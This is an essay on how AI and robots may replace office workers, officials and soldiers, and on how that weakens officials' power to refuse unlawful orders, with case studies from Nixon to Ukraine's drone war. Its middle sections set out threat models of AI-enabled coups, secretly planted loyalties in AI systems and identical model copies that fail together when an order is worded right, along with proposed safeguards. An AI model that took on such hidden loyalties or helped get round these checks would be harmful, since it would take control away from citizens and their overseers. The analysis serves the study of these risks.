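Low wages protect outsourced office workers less than other workers in poor countries, because the client compares the AI's price with the outsourcing company's bill, not with the worker's pay. Suppose a call-centre agent in Manila earns $3 an hour and handles five calls an hour, and the client pays the outsourcing company $10 an hour. An AI service priced at $1 a call would handle the same five calls for $5, which is half the client's current bill but more than the agent's wage. The outsourcing company could cut its price, but not below the cost of wages, offices and managers.

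The work is also unusually easy to hand over to AI. It already takes place on computers, often follows written scripts, and comes with records of how well each call went. A client can switch by letting a contract expire, without dismissing anyone.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that generative AI is already changing jobs in South Asia by reshaping global supply chains, especially at firms with international ties. But it also finds that ChatGPT has displaced far more workers in high-income countries, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. These findings are compatible if growing domestic firms are hiring more office workers than exporters are cutting.

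Outsourcing companies might gain business for a while. If AI narrows the difference between good and mediocre workers, as it seems to have done on Upwork, clients have more reason to hire the cheapest. That advantage would last only while the AI still needed a person to work with it.

### What stays human longest

In ageing rich countries such as South Korea, Japan and Germany, high wages encourage employers to automate offices, and a shortage of workers encourages them to automate factories, so the gap between the two should be shortest there. Administration and mass production could lose most of their workers within a few years of each other, while people would continue to do repairs, construction and elderly care the longest. A shortage of young people also gives armies a reason to automate. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, to 450,000, so soldiers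 there may be replaced no later than factory workers.

China could have a short gap in some places and a long one in others. In China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), the humanoid maker AgiBot says it ran eight robots around the clock for six days in June on a tablet production line in Nanchang. The robots loaded and unloaded parts, a job that people still do at Xiaomi's phone plant. AgiBot says its first workstation took about four months to set up and later ones took one to two weeks. If that is right, large electronics plants could copy a working installation quickly. An AgiBot executive also listed freedom from unscheduled absences, which would include strikes, among the robots' advantages.

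The same company says that the main obstacle to selling more humanoids is finding profitable uses for them, not manufacturing capacity. The payback formula would predict this at Chinese wages, especially if the robots are slow. Small workshops in inland provinces, building sites and farms will therefore probably keep their workers long after the big coastal factories have replaced most of theirs. Even in China, which buys the most robots, production as a whole could rely on human workers for longer than administration does.

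Low-wage service exporters such as the Philippines come closest to the predicted order, and probably have some of the longest gaps between the automation of office work and physical work. The Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.8 million people, less than 4% of the country's workers, but its revenue equals about 8% of national output. These jobs could go early, while people continue to do farming, construction and most domestic factory work for decades because robots cost more than the workers they would replace. Some former call-centre staff might find work operating robots abroad, though few such jobs exist yet. Because the first workers replaced would be serving foreign companies, the government would lose tax revenue but still depend just as much on officials to run its own offices.

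In the poorest countries, machines may replace few office or physical workers for a long time. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to generative AI, and only one in ten people in those jobs has internet access. Government offices may be an exception. The World Bank finds that public administration has more tasks suited to generative AI than other sectors, particularly in low- and lower-middle-income countries, though poor data are the most common obstacle to using it. The payback formula is also a poor guide to what governments will buy. A firm has no reason to replace a clerk who earns $3 an hour with software that costs $4 an hour, but a ruler might pay the extra dollar for a tax office that takes no bribes or never questions an order.

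## What is lost when officials can no longer refuse?

A ruler who pays extra for a tax office that never questions orders is paying to get rid of people who can obstruct them. Suppose a president wants to punish a newspaper by having its owners audited. An inspector who objects can report that the figures don't justify an audit, and few people outside the office could tell whether that is true. She can also put the file at the bottom of the pile, ask the lawyers for an opinion, tell a journalist, resign, or do nothing and hope the president forgets. Resigning or objecting openly may end her career. Delay and neglect are safer because they look like an ordinary backlog to her superiors.

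### Why rulers depend on officials

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of officials' power to resist a ruler a century ago. In *Bureaucracy*, he compared a ruler facing trained officials to a "dilettante" facing experts, and added that officials protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret. He thought this left absolute monarchs weaker than constitutional ones, because an absolute monarch can only ask his officials what they are doing, while a constitutional king can also learn it from public criticism. Weber's example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose angry decrees abolishing serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them. Prussia abolished serfdom in 1807, 21 years after Frederick died.

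AI could weaken the experts' advantage before it replaces any of them. Weber describes how rulers set up councils so that experts would keep each other in check. Software able to read every file in a ministry could do this much faster. It could have shown Frederick within minutes which districts had ignored his decree.

Weber believed that being indispensable to the state did not in itself make officials powerful. He pointed out that slaves gained no power even where they did all the work. A single official cannot normally stop the administration from working, and a ruler can replace one who resists with somebody who wants promotion. Only officials with money or social standing of their own are in a position to risk their posts. In 1899, for example, landowning Prussian officials who also sat in parliament voted against the Kaiser's plan for a canal from the Rhine to the Elbe. The government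 suspended about 20 of them, and parliament still refused to approve the whole canal.

Officials' habit of obedience also serves whoever is in charge. Weber observed that an occupying army needs to replace only the people at the top, because the rest keep working. So citizens could never rely on officials to refuse, even when officials had the power to.

Brehm and Gates, in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, studied how American officials divide their effort between carrying out a policy, doing as little as possible and working against it. Using surveys, observation and administrative records, they found that supervisors' power to punish explained little of how hard officials worked. The nature of the job, the opinions of colleagues and the public they served mattered more. A ruler cannot expect threats alone to get much work out of an office that thinks an order is wrong. If colleagues matter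 that much, automation may make refusal harder well before it empties an office, because an inspector who works with three people and a lot of software may not have the backing that 40 colleagues would give her.

### Two refusals under Nixon

In September 1972, John Dean, President Richard Nixon's White House counsel, gave the head of the US tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred political opponents to investigate. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in his safe and gave it to Congress the following year. Congressional staff found no evidence that the tax service had acted on it.

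On 20 October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening.

The number of people each order needed explains the different results better than rank or courage, since all the men who refused were senior and risked their jobs. Dismissing Cox took one signature, so Nixon could go down the hierarchy until someone signed. Investigating hundreds of taxpayers would have taken many inspectors, any of whom might have revealed the order. Walters also had his superior's support, and Nixon could hardly dismiss him openly for refusing to harass the opposition. If software had been able to do the audits, Nixon would have needed only one person willing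 to start it.

Richardson's resignation did not save Cox's job, but it did warn the public. The protests were so strong that Nixon agreed within days to hand over tapes he had been withholding, and a new special prosecutor took over within two weeks. A ruler who replaces officials with software also removes the people who could warn the public by resigning.

### Staff loyal to one leader

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes an extreme case of this loss. If AI could do the jobs of soldiers, civil servants and other workers better than people, a leader could staff the state with systems built to obey one person. The leader could then seize power without persuading anyone, and later replace even the allies who had helped.

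In the civilian version of the argument, a popular president orders AI systems installed throughout the executive branch. The systems put presidential directives first and check only minimally for legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow the systems. The president could then use powers that governments now do not fully use for lack of staff, for example by enforcing minor laws only against opponents. Losing officials who can refuse would be especially serious in bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

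In the military version, an army threatened by a rival hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Automating part of the army could be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

Forethought assumes AI far more capable than today's, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Replacing civilian officials requires only cognitive automation, so it could become possible years earlier. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI agents that could do many civil servants' jobs while obeying the president perfectly. In a discussion with Goldsmith, a fellow law professor, Rozenshtein argues that the AI of the next three to five years could already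 massively increase a president's control. His reason, quoted by DiNapoli (2026), is that the real constraint on presidents "has always been practical, not constitutional". That overstates the history, since Nixon gave up the tapes in obedience to a court order. But it fits the tax list, which Nixon's staff had no legal right to use and which failed because officials would not act on it.

Forethought thinks AI systems would not be loyal to one leader by default, because many people will press for systems that follow the law. But leaders have obvious reasons to want obedience, and a crisis could give them an excuse to skip the safeguards. Writing down what an AI official should do may be the hardest problem, because "follow the law" is unclear when a president and a court disagree about what the law is.

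The systems might also obey someone other than the government. An executive at an AI company could build in a secret loyalty that government testers fail to find, and an elected government would then lose control of the systems that do its work.

Forethought proposes safeguards at several points:

- Developers would train AI to follow the law, let independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and keep logs of what people ask it to do. The AI would alert outsiders if somebody asked for help with a coup.
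- Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised supplier could not deliver the whole army.
- No single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Each officer could control a small group of machines, or large groups could act only on orders that several people had approved, perhaps with a court able to veto them.
- More tentatively, governments could forbid fully autonomous weapons to fire on their own citizens, and fit them with off-switches that don't depend on the AI's judgement.

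Splitting command works by keeping people in posts where they can refuse, so it gives up some of the speed and savings that make automation attractive. A determined leader could also abolish many of these rules. Forethought replies that changing some of them requires other people's consent, and that many leaders would seize power only if it were easy. The second point is plausible for an established democracy, but much less so where a ruler is already looking for a way to stay in office.

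### What governments have handed to AI

The US government lost many of its staff in 2025, mostly for reasons other than AI. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reports that nearly 378,000 people left 22 major agencies during the year and about 127,000 joined. From December 2024 to January 2026 their combined workforce shrank by nearly 256,000, or more than 11%. The president had ordered cuts, and agencies paid people to leave, laid others off and restricted hiring.

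Federal departments' staff losses appear to reflect political priorities much more than automation. The Department of Education lost over 45% of its staff, while the Department of Homeland Security lost about 1%. Homeland Security employs many border and airport officers whose work AI cannot do, but in 2025 AI could not have done the work of nearly half the Department of Education's staff either.

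Agencies soon found that they needed some of the people back. Newhouse (2026), in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*, reports that the government's personnel office disputed this and stressed that around 85% of the departures remained unfilled. Together, the 20,600 and 85% figures imply that nearly 140,000 people left under the programs. They don't show whether AI took over the work of employees whom agencies didn't replace or whether that work stopped.

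Agencies use far more AI than before, but the reported totals are a poor measure of the increase. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 uses. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 105%, because it starts from a lower figure for 2024, and finds that only about half of the uses had reached the pilot stage. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 largely because it changed what it reported. The totals exclude the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

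Much of this AI helps officials to write and search, and an official who drafts with it can still refuse to sign the result. More than three-quarters of the large agencies have given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees each. A State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). That is 5% of a 40-hour week, less than half the percentage of staff that the average agency lost. Agencies also use AI to help write regulations, and critics fear that this will make decisions harder to explain and defend (Newhouse, 2026, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*).

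Other tools check what officials have done. At the Administration for Children and Families, which funds social programmes, two AI tools look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. FedScoop reports that Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office, has suggested using AI more widely to keep agencies in line with "presidential intent". Such tools make it much harder for officials to quietly ignore orders, even though they replace nobody. Frederick's officials could ignore a decree because he had no practical way to search their files.

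It is harder to tell when AI has begun to make the decision itself. US agencies must take extra precautions when AI is the "principal basis" for a decision with serious consequences. They exempted 110 uses that the rules presumed to be high-impact, often because they said AI was not the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to judge whether AI is the principal basis. An official who approves 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, so although she formally makes the decisions, she will rarely find a reason to refuse a recommendation.

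AI can also affect who becomes an official. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the personnel office thinks AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably doesn't need the extra precautions. A government could use such a tool to favour compliant applicants, and rejected applicants would struggle to prove it.

Some officials want AI to act first and report afterwards. Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT security at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. He would give AI agents few privileges and monitor them continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the border agency, argued at the same event for keeping people involved. Rojas was talking about computer systems, but his reasoning could be extended to decisions about people's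 benefits. A government that cuts staff for political reasons can later cite the shortage as a reason to stop requiring human approval.

The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious plan, a two-year programme to move half of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents, including for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt the agents, so ministers have little reason to keep a slow human check. The Dubai Media Office says the cabinet has since approved a first list of services for citizens, residents and businesses, and training for 80,000 federal employees. The plan doesn't show how many decisions will go ahead without an official, and the training doesn't mean that employees will be dismissed.

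A government can remove officials from decisions without advanced AI. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used software that averaged people's annual earnings over the year, compared the average with what they had reported each fortnight, and sent debt notices. The method was unlawful, and more than 400,000 people received false or inflated debts. Some of the agency's own staff told their managers that the debts were wrong, but the software could issue them without the staff's agreement. The practice ended only after a court challenge in 2019.

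### When refusal does harm

Frederick's officials were protecting serfdom, and many of the local ones were landowners who profited from it. County registrars in the American South used similar methods to keep Black citizens from voting, including delays and unfair literacy tests. In 1965 Congress made government more democratic by taking power away from these officials. It suspended the tests and authorised federal examiners to register voters where local officials would not. In Mississippi the share of eligible Black citizens registered to vote rose from about 7% to about 60% in two years.

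Corruption also relies on the power to delay. An official who can hold up a building permit can demand a bribe to let it through. If software handles applications in order of arrival, applicants have nobody at the counter to bribe. Whoever controls the software could still sell favours, and on a larger scale, but fewer people could do it.

Elected governments also have a fair complaint, because officials who ignore a policy change that people voted for have overruled the voters. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* endorses President Donald Trump's view that the federal bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire.

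A legal objection is easier to defend than silent neglect, because it comes with a reason that a court, a journalist or a voter can examine. A country with independent courts might be better off if its officials could object openly but could no longer lose files on purpose. But if judges obey the ruler, objecting openly may only get the official fired, and losing the file may be the only way left to refuse.

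### Can AI refuse unlawful orders?

If AI replaces officials, developers could try to make it refuse as a good official would. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would benefit the people they work for. The law already expects this of human agents, such as employees acting for a company.

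Software has no salary to lose and no family to threaten, and it can record every order it receives. A program could have required a stated purpose for the helicopter flight over Seoul as firmly as Colonel Kim did. But it might have accepted a false explanation that would have made him suspicious.

Obeying the law does not always prevent harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions that are harmless when people do them become harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. A tax inspector may lawfully audit a critic of the government whose return looks odd. Software could examine every critic's return overnight and find a lawful reason to audit most of those critics.

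Replacing officials with copies of one AI model also makes their refusals less independent. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten officials, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If ten copies of a model with the same 10% chance replace them and all respond alike, the chance is only 10%. A model that refused 99% of unlawful orders would be a better check than the ten officials, but anyone who found a wording it accepted would get past all ten posts. Using models from several suppliers would restore some of the independence.

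A government can also replace a model that refuses, so it matters whether the supplier will provide another. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) recounts that a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Forethought counts such contract terms among the safeguards that a government cannot remove alone, which is true of an existing contract, but the government can look for another supplier with fewer conditions. O'Keefe would require the executive to get Congress's approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

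Logs have a similar weakness, since they restrain a ruler only if someone outside the ruler's control can read them. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, points out that fully automating surveillance or law enforcement can eliminate whistleblowing. A clerk can leak a document to a newspaper, but an AI system can alert outsiders only if its developers built in that ability and its owner leaves it on.

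### Decisions that need somebody at the door

Software can order an eviction, but somebody still has to go to the building, remove the people and change the locks. In October 2008 Tom Dart, the sheriff of the county that includes Chicago, stopped evicting people from foreclosed homes because many were tenants who had paid their rent and didn't know about their landlord's debts. He resumed later that month, after the courts agreed to new protections for tenants. Seizing a car or closing a workshop also requires people to be there, and they may notice a sick child the file doesn't mention or find that the address is wrong.

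Officials can impose many other penalties without sending anyone to enforce them in person. An office can stop a pension, cancel a licence or block a passport by changing a record. In February 2022 Canada's government used emergency powers against lorry drivers blockading the centre of Ottawa. Banks froze more than 200 accounts without anyone having to confront the protesters, but the police still had to clear the streets.

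## Have drones already automated armed force?

People who predict that machines will take over armed force last usually treat two kinds of force as one job, although they require very different skills. Destructive coercion works by killing, wounding or wrecking, or by threatening to. Custodial coercion works by controlling living people, as in arrest, detention, crowd control and occupation. For example, the police had to clear the streets of Ottawa in person because the government wanted to remove the drivers without killing them. In Ukraine, drones already cause most of the casualties among Russian soldiers, but keeping the drones flying takes a great many people.

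### Why killing from a distance takes little dexterity

A drone attack has few steps. The drone flies to an area, a person or a program finds a target, and the drone drops a bomb or crashes into the target and explodes. It doesn't have to pick up, turn or fit anything. It also needs less precision than a robot plugging in a cable, since the robot can fail because it is a millimetre off, while an explosion can wound people several metres away.

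Failed attempts also matter much less in drone attacks than in housework. One failure can ruin a job that requires a household robot to complete ten steps in a row, but an attacker who sends several drones at one target needs only one to hit. If each drone independently has a probability *p* of hitting, the chance that at least one of *n* drones hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For five drones with a 30% chance each, that is about 83%. A 70% failure rate would be unacceptable in a kitchen robot, but an army can accept it from drones that cost a few hundred dollars each.

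Years of fighting have also simplified the environment near the front for drones, much as engineers simplify a factory for robots by removing whatever might cause errors. Most civilians have left, so a person moving there is probably a soldier. In a town, the same drone would have to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

Some killing requires so little skill that a landmine can do it without moving or seeing. Armies have used mines to block territory for more than a century. But military engineers have long taught that an enemy can soon clear a path through a minefield if nobody is watching it, and drones can now do much of that watching.

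### Seven casualties in ten

Many of the attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. Both sides also use loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they or their operators find a target, then crash into it.

Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or permanently put out of action in September 2026. Drones accounted for 32,739 of them, or 71%, according to Rushton's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) says that the army has video of all these drone strikes and that Brave1, a government technology agency, verified them.

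These are one side's figures for its enemy's losses, and the two totals come from different methods. Units also have a reason to claim as many hits as they can, because verified hits earn points that they can exchange for drones and other equipment. But the drone commander Robert Brovdi says the real toll is higher because his pilots count only verified losses (Mukhina 2026, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*). Even if a third of September's claimed drone casualties were false and we removed them from both totals, drones would still account for 62% of casualties.

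*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a higher estimate from the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, but it is for the share of strikes, not casualties. The two shares can differ because one artillery shell can wound several people, while many drones hit vehicles or equipment.

Drones have replaced other machines as well as soldiers. Rushton reports that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults, because drones can attack anything within about 20 kilometres of the front and tanks are easy to see.

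Casualties have not risen in proportion to the number of drones. Monthly casualties stayed between 26,000 and 34,000 from January to September, although h.ua's *Українські дрони задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026) reports that the defence procurement agency ordered 300% more drones in 2026 than in the year before. Those drones may not all have been delivered, and many drones carry supplies or shoot down other drones. Even so, the steady casualty figures suggest that something other than the number of drones, such as a shortage of trained crews or exposed targets, now limits the harm they do.

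### What AI has taken over from the pilot

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to automate. A pilot who loses the radio link also loses the video feed, often just as the drone descends towards its target. AI can take over for this final approach. Once the pilot chooses a target on the screen, the software tracks it and steers the drone into it. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports growing use of such guidance and growing concern that jamming will become less effective against it.

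Software also helps find targets. A soldier quoted in Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) says AI can spot a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it before the pilot has seen it. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* says AI can navigate and correct a drone's route, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

Automating the final approach saves very little of the pilot's time. If a flight lasts 20 minutes and software controls the last 30 seconds, the pilot is free for 2.5% of the flight. The benefit is that more drones hit their targets. Suppose a crew of three launches ten drones a day and two of them hit. If AI raises that to six, the same three people do three times as much damage. An army could then cut its crews by two-thirds, but one short of pilots will probably keep them all and hit more targets.

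One person could run many drones only if software did most of the flying and searching. Some weapons can already fly and search on their own. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. It is unclear whether the drones in that attack chose their own targets. Choosing whom to attack is much harder than flying to a fixed location, which cruise missiles could do decades ago.

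Most drone strikes still depend on a pilot. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, describes how the two sides are competing to move toward full autonomy. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI might take the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

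### Ground robots carry more than they fight

An uncrewed ground vehicle is a wheeled or tracked military robot that is driven remotely or partly drives itself. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that Ukraine used these robots for more than 100,000 missions between 1 January and 20 August 2026, or one every three and a half minutes. The monthly number of missions rose from 7,511 in January to 31,398 in October, and almost every brigade now has a ground-robot unit, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026).

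Very few of these missions involve fighting. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2% are combat. Trucks cannot safely approach the front, so soldiers have often had to carry ammunition, water and batteries the last few kilometres on foot. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. If a soldier can carry 25 kilograms, moving 300 tons on foot would take about 12,000 trips a month, or 400 a day. Robots are therefore saving a lot of labour as well as lives, and Bidochko argues that they do more to take over work than to make the army deadlier.

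Robots also bring back the wounded. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, one travelled about 12 kilometres each way to fetch a casualty. The round trip took 12 hours, averaging two kilometres an hour, which is slower than walking. A Russian drone hit the robot on the way, but the wounded man survived. In another case, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. A seventh robot brought him back after the Russians had destroyed the first six, losses that no commander could have justified if they had been human rescue teams.

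Some attacks use no infantry. In May 2026 a Ukrainian brigade attacked with three robots, one of which distracted the defenders while another carried 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*. In July an uncrewed boat carried an armed robot to Kinburn Spit, on the Black Sea, where the robot drove ashore and opened fire. Ukrainian forces have also used large drones to drop attack robots behind Russian lines (Udinmwen, 2026, *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots*).

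Robots can help to hold a position. Ukraine's Third Army Corps has said that a robot with a heavy machine gun defended one for about 45 days. Soldiers did not occupy the position itself, but they had to reload and maintain the robot every two days.

The largest reported robot assault failed. In November 2026, Russian channels said 28 armed Ukrainian robots had attacked near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Eighteen carried anti-tank weapons, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight were meant to blow themselves up. The channels also said Russian forces had repelled the attack, but they have reason to exaggerate both the threat and their side's success against it. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that Russian drones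 defeated the robots, but thinks the next 28 might get through.

Ground robots have a harder job than aircraft. Hills and trees block their radio signals, mud and craters stop them, and drones can attack them from above. If the 28 robots had reached the Russian trenches, they could have killed or driven out the defenders, but soldiers would still have had to search the dugouts, take prisoners and prepare the position against a counterattack. In Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive that autumn, robots got through Russian lines and cleared the way, but infantry still had to follow, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026).

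Soldiers also have to take over again when robots run out. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine destroyed or disabled more than 500 Russian ground robots in August. By late November, Ukraine said it had hit more than 4,000 in 2026 and that the losses were forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs. Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026) notes that the General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022. The higher figure may include robots that were damaged or hit twice. If the claim about supply runs is right, an army that automates its deliveries still needs people in reserve to do them.

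### The people behind the machines

In 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, including mechanics and the analysts who studied its video. A first-person-view drone needs a much smaller team, often three or four people. One flies the drone, another may watch the map or a second drone's video, and someone fits the battery and the explosive. Others drive, repair drones and choose where to send them.

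| Job | Main kind of work | What could replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Cognitive | Software that flies the drone and picks targets |
| Analyst | Cognitive | Software that searches video and suggests targets |
| Loader | Physical | Machines that swap batteries and explosives |
| Repairer | Physical | Drones cheap enough to throw away |
| Supply driver | Mixed | Ground robots |
| Factory worker | Physical | Automated assembly lines |

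Because pilots and analysts do mostly cognitive work, AI is likely to replace them before loaders and repairers. A pilot sees the target and can refuse to attack it. A loader may not know where the drone is going, so the loader can refuse to prepare any drones but can hardly refuse one particular killing. An army could therefore lose the people best placed to object to an unlawful attack while it still needed many others to operate its drones.

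Even with today's technology, a small part of an army can do much of its killing. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch that Brovdi commands, said it killed or wounded 2,699 Russian infantry in the first five days of October 2026, or about 540 a day. All Ukrainian drone units together averaged about 1,110 a day between 1 and 25 October, so the branch accounted for roughly half of the drone units' total. Brovdi had put the branch at only about 2% of the armed forces in 2025. It has grown since then, and it relies on other units to hold the line in front of it and bring in supplies.

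Ground robots need few operators too. InternetUA reports that the robots the Ukrainian government is buying must allow remote control and send video to an operator. October's 31,398 missions came to about 1,010 a day. If each took six hours of an operator's time, the whole army would need about 760 operators working eight-hour shifts each day. This estimate leaves out the people who load, recover and repair the robots, who could easily outnumber the operators.

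Drone factories need fewer workers than the number of drones suggests. If assembling a small drone took two hours, about 1,000 full-time workers could assemble a million a year. Making the motors, batteries and electronics takes many more people, but much of that work happens in China. This gives Ukrainian workers less power to stop drone production, and the Chinese government more, than if all the parts came from Ukraine. Ukraine had also signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots by July 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Более 16 600 миссий за июнь*.

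### Out of danger, but still in the army

A machine can keep a soldier out of danger without replacing the soldier. A drone pilot who attacks a trench from a cellar ten kilometres away is much safer than a rifleman who storms it, but the army has to feed, train and pay them both. Ukraine's defence ministry says the purpose of ground robots is to reduce the risk to people, which they could do without making the army smaller.

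Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a unit of attack robots, says that robots did up to 80% of the supply work and 90% of the evacuation of wounded during Operation Vivaldi, and in effect replaced about 6,000 infantrymen. He has an interest in promoting robots. The 6,000 seem to be people whom commanders would otherwise have had to send into danger, rather than people who left the army, and many of them were probably never available.

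*'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) shows how short of soldiers Ukraine is. Front-line units are often at 50% to 60% of full strength, and in some sectors no more than 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front, an average of at most one every 400 metres. Drones, mines and artillery have allowed Ukraine to defend the gaps, so it clearly needs fewer infantry per kilometre than it would without them. But analysts estimate that the army is still short of 300,000 people, a shortage that would matter less if drones had removed the need for soldiers.

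Part of the shortage comes from people refusing to serve. In January 2026 Fedorov said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and around two million men were evading mobilisation. Their reasons vary, and many are exhausted or afraid rather than opposed to the government. Their absence weakens the army, but machines reduce the effect by doing some of the missing soldiers' work. A democracy resisting an invasion has good reason to want such machines, but a ruler could also use them to continue an unpopular war after many citizens had refused to fight.

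Drones also make it harder for soldiers to secretly refuse to kill. A rifleman who doesn't want to kill can aim high, and his officers may never know. A drone pilot works through a camera, and commanders can watch the video live or check the recording later. A unit that keeps missing also earns fewer points to spend on equipment. Pilots can still refuse openly. They can also claim that jamming cut the signal, but the flight log may show whether it did.

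Removing approval steps to speed up decisions removes another opportunity to object. According to Bidochko, officers in the Third Army Corps told Ukrainian reporters that a shared live picture lets a battle captain coordinate units directly instead of waiting for approval to pass up and down the hierarchy. This helps in a battle that may be over in minutes, but Colonel Kim could delay the helicopters over Seoul only because they needed his approval.

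### Guns that guard a border

Fixed guns don't even have to move around. South Korea's SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed in the 2000s, combines cameras with a machine gun. It can detect a person approaching and demand a password. South Korea tested it in 2010 near the Demilitarized Zone, the strip of land between the two Koreas. Some accounts say it had a mode that let it fire without human permission, but the manufacturer said a person had to decide whether to fire.

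The zone suits an automatic gun unusually well because almost nobody is allowed to enter it. The software has to recognise people, but it rarely has to distinguish those who are allowed there from those who aren't. But some of the people who cross are not attackers. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier climbed the fences unnoticed, walked to a South Korean barracks and knocked on the door. The soldiers inside took him in, and he defected. A better sensor would have detected him sooner, but an automatic gun could only have been used to threaten or shoot him.

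Israel relied more heavily on remote weapons. From about 2008 its army mounted machine guns on towers along the barrier around Gaza. Soldiers in control rooms, many of them young women doing their military service, watched the cameras and could fire the guns with a commander's approval. In 2021 the country finished a $1 billion upgrade of the barrier that added an underground wall and more sensors.

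On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on cameras, communication masts and remote guns. Without video or a working link, the operators could no longer see the border or fire. Attackers broke through the barrier in dozens of places and overran the base at Nahal Oz, where many of the border observers worked, killing 15 of them and taking seven hostage. Fewer than 1,000 soldiers were guarding the border against several thousand attackers.

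The remote guns failed together because they depended on the same communications, much as Waymo's cars all needed help during the San Francisco blackout. Cutting one link does not disarm guards at separate posts, though they can also panic or be surprised. The guns' operators had been moved away from the fence but were still close enough for the attackers to reach.

Technology was only part of the failure. Some of the observers watching the border cameras had reported for months that Hamas fighters appeared to be rehearsing an attack, but their superiors dismissed the warnings. More soldiers at the border, or officers who took the warnings seriously, might have limited the disaster even with the same guns. Within days Israel called up about 300,000 reservists, because remote weapons could not retake the towns that Hamas had attacked or fight inside Gaza.

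### Which kinds of force come early

Drones can already kill at a distance, often more cheaply than artillery, and armies use them on a huge scale. By those three measures, automation has gone further in destructive coercion than in most factory work, and much further than in plumbing or cooking. The prediction that machines will take over force last is therefore wrong about this kind of force. It could also be wrong about pilots and analysts, whom software may replace at about the same time as clerks.

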